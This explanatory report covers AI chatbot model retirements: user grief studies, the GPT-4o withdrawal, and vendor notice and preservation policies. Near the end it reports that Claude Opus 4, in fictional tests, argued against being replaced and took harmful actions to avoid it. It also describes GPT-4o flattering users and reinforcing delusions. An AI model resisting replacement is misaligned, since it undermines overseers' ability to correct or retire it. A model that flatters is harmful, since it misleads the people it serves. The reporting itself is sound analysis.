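OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second withdrawal, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that only 0.1 per cent of daily users still chose it. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If free users still couldn't select the model, the figure understates demand among those who could. For example, if one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users.

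Users protested again, under the slogan "#keep4o". Six months of overlap had not been enough for everyone, though it gave the others time to move. Nobody seems to have given random groups of users different withdrawal dates to measure how much a longer overlap helps.

### What posts on Reddit can show

The largest measurement of the reaction comes from De Freitas and colleagues (2026), whose paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* compares a change to ChatGPT with one to Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from forums about the two products. In February 2023, Replika's developer suddenly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The removal also affected adults in other countries.

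De Freitas and colleagues classified posts from the 30 days before and after each change:

| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Loss posts that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replika, February 2023** | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| **ChatGPT, August 2025** | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

The last column covers only posts that expressed an attachment-related loss. These posts used words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which are signs of distress but not diagnoses. Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

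Users may have reacted more strongly to the change in Replika because it is a companion app. But the type of change may also explain the difference, since Replika's developer removed a feature that some subscribers had paid for, while OpenAI replaced the whole model. This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on Reddit choose to do so and are more likely to be heavy users. The percentages are also of posts, not people. Suppose a forum had 1,000 posts before a change, 200 of them negative. If the regulars posted the same numbers after the change and newcomers added 194 negative posts, the negative share would rise from 20 to 33 per cent without any regular changing their mind. A few upset people posting many times could have the same effect.

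Even so, the timing makes it likely that the model change caused much of the rise. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found a similar jump in a forum for people with AI companions. Immediately after the GPT-5 update, posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations and posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69. According to the paper, the jump alone does not prove causation.

Users also complain about a changed personality when no one has announced a new model. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), 22 per cent of the discussions about models were about personality drift within the same version. Some of these users may have noticed a real update, since OpenAI often changed models without renaming them, while others may have been mistaken. An operator that uses complaints as a warning sign needs to know how many it normally receives.

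A separate study suggests that "grief" isn't always an exaggeration. De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, compared with losing other things they liked. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed. These were predictions, not reactions to a real loss, but they suggest that a satisfaction survey asking only about disappointment could miss what attached users feel.

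### Notice periods and preservation

OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex on 23 December 2026, about a month after confirming the date. Blake (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, reports that the model is two generations old and that OpenAI wants to free computing capacity. Some users object that GPT-6.2 is inferior. OpenAI's published comparisons don't directly address this objection, because they compare the chat version of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, which people who stayed on GPT-5.6 had skipped.

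OpenAI has given ChatGPT users very different amounts of notice before retiring a model. In 2026 it gave 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026). API customers often keep a model for longer. GPT-5.5, for example, left ChatGPT on 14 October but stayed available through the API, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported.

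The API policies come from OpenAI's list of retired models, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum notice** | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for public models | "Advance notice", no minimum given |
| **A recent case** | Two GPT-4o snapshots: 3 months | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days |
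| **After withdrawal** | Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity | Requests fail | Requests fail, or go to a newer model |
| **Promise to preserve the parameters** | None in the policy | For at least the company's lifetime | None in the policy |

OpenAI's minimum notice period is the longest, but it hasn't always kept to it. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down two dated GPT-4o snapshots, on 14 January 2027. They appear to be general models, which should have had six months' notice. The policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't give either reason in its list.

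Anthropic promises a shorter notice period and has kept to it. Every notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days, although Claude Opus 3 had more than six months. Anthropic also gives an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after its release, so customers can plan before they receive notice.

Google's practice is the hardest to predict. It gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and announced the replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same note as the redirect. But it has kept the older Gemini 2.5 models available until further notice for customers who already used them. Google Cloud has its own schedule and closes a model to new access a month before retiring it.

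Sixty days is tight for a small company. A 50-day canary like the one above would leave only 10 days for adapting the prompt and repeating the safety tests. A company that switches in the last week will also have only a few days in which it can return to the old model. Small companies should therefore start testing a replacement when one becomes available, without waiting for the retirement notice.

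### Keeping or withdrawing an old model

Keeping the old model in service lets people finish work that depends on it and lets operators switch back if they need to. Researchers also need access to it, because once a model is gone, nobody can run a newly invented safety test on it to find out whether its successor improved.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) argues that retiring a model can pose a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic suggests that gentler retirement practices, along with training, could reduce this risk. It also speculates that models might have interests that matter morally.

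Anthropic interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then published a trial version of a support page. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

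Storing a model's parameters costs little, but it doesn't help users or researchers who have no access to them. Running the model costs more, because it needs processors to hold its parameters, even when few people use it, and staff to maintain its filters. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Known faults are a stronger reason to withdraw a model than cost. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that a critic, Terre, argued GPT-4o's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 supports the point about flattery. Terre also treated the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem. This argument is weaker, because people protest when they lose any product they value, and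 they also protested GPT-5.6's retirement.

An old model's protections also become less effective over time. Attackers have had longer to find jailbreaks for it, and its training may predate newer rules for conversations with teenagers or people in distress. The developer could retrain it, but enough retraining would change the behaviour that users wanted to keep. Updating the filters would change the model less, but wouldn't correct answers that flatter users instead of being honest.

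Restricting an old model to its existing users, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, works well for companies whose software depends on it. Doing the same with GPT-4o would have kept the most attached users on the model most likely to flatter them. The developer of such a model could keep it available to researchers and to companies that have tested it for their own use, while giving ordinary users a fixed withdrawal date, several months of overlap and a way to export their conversations.
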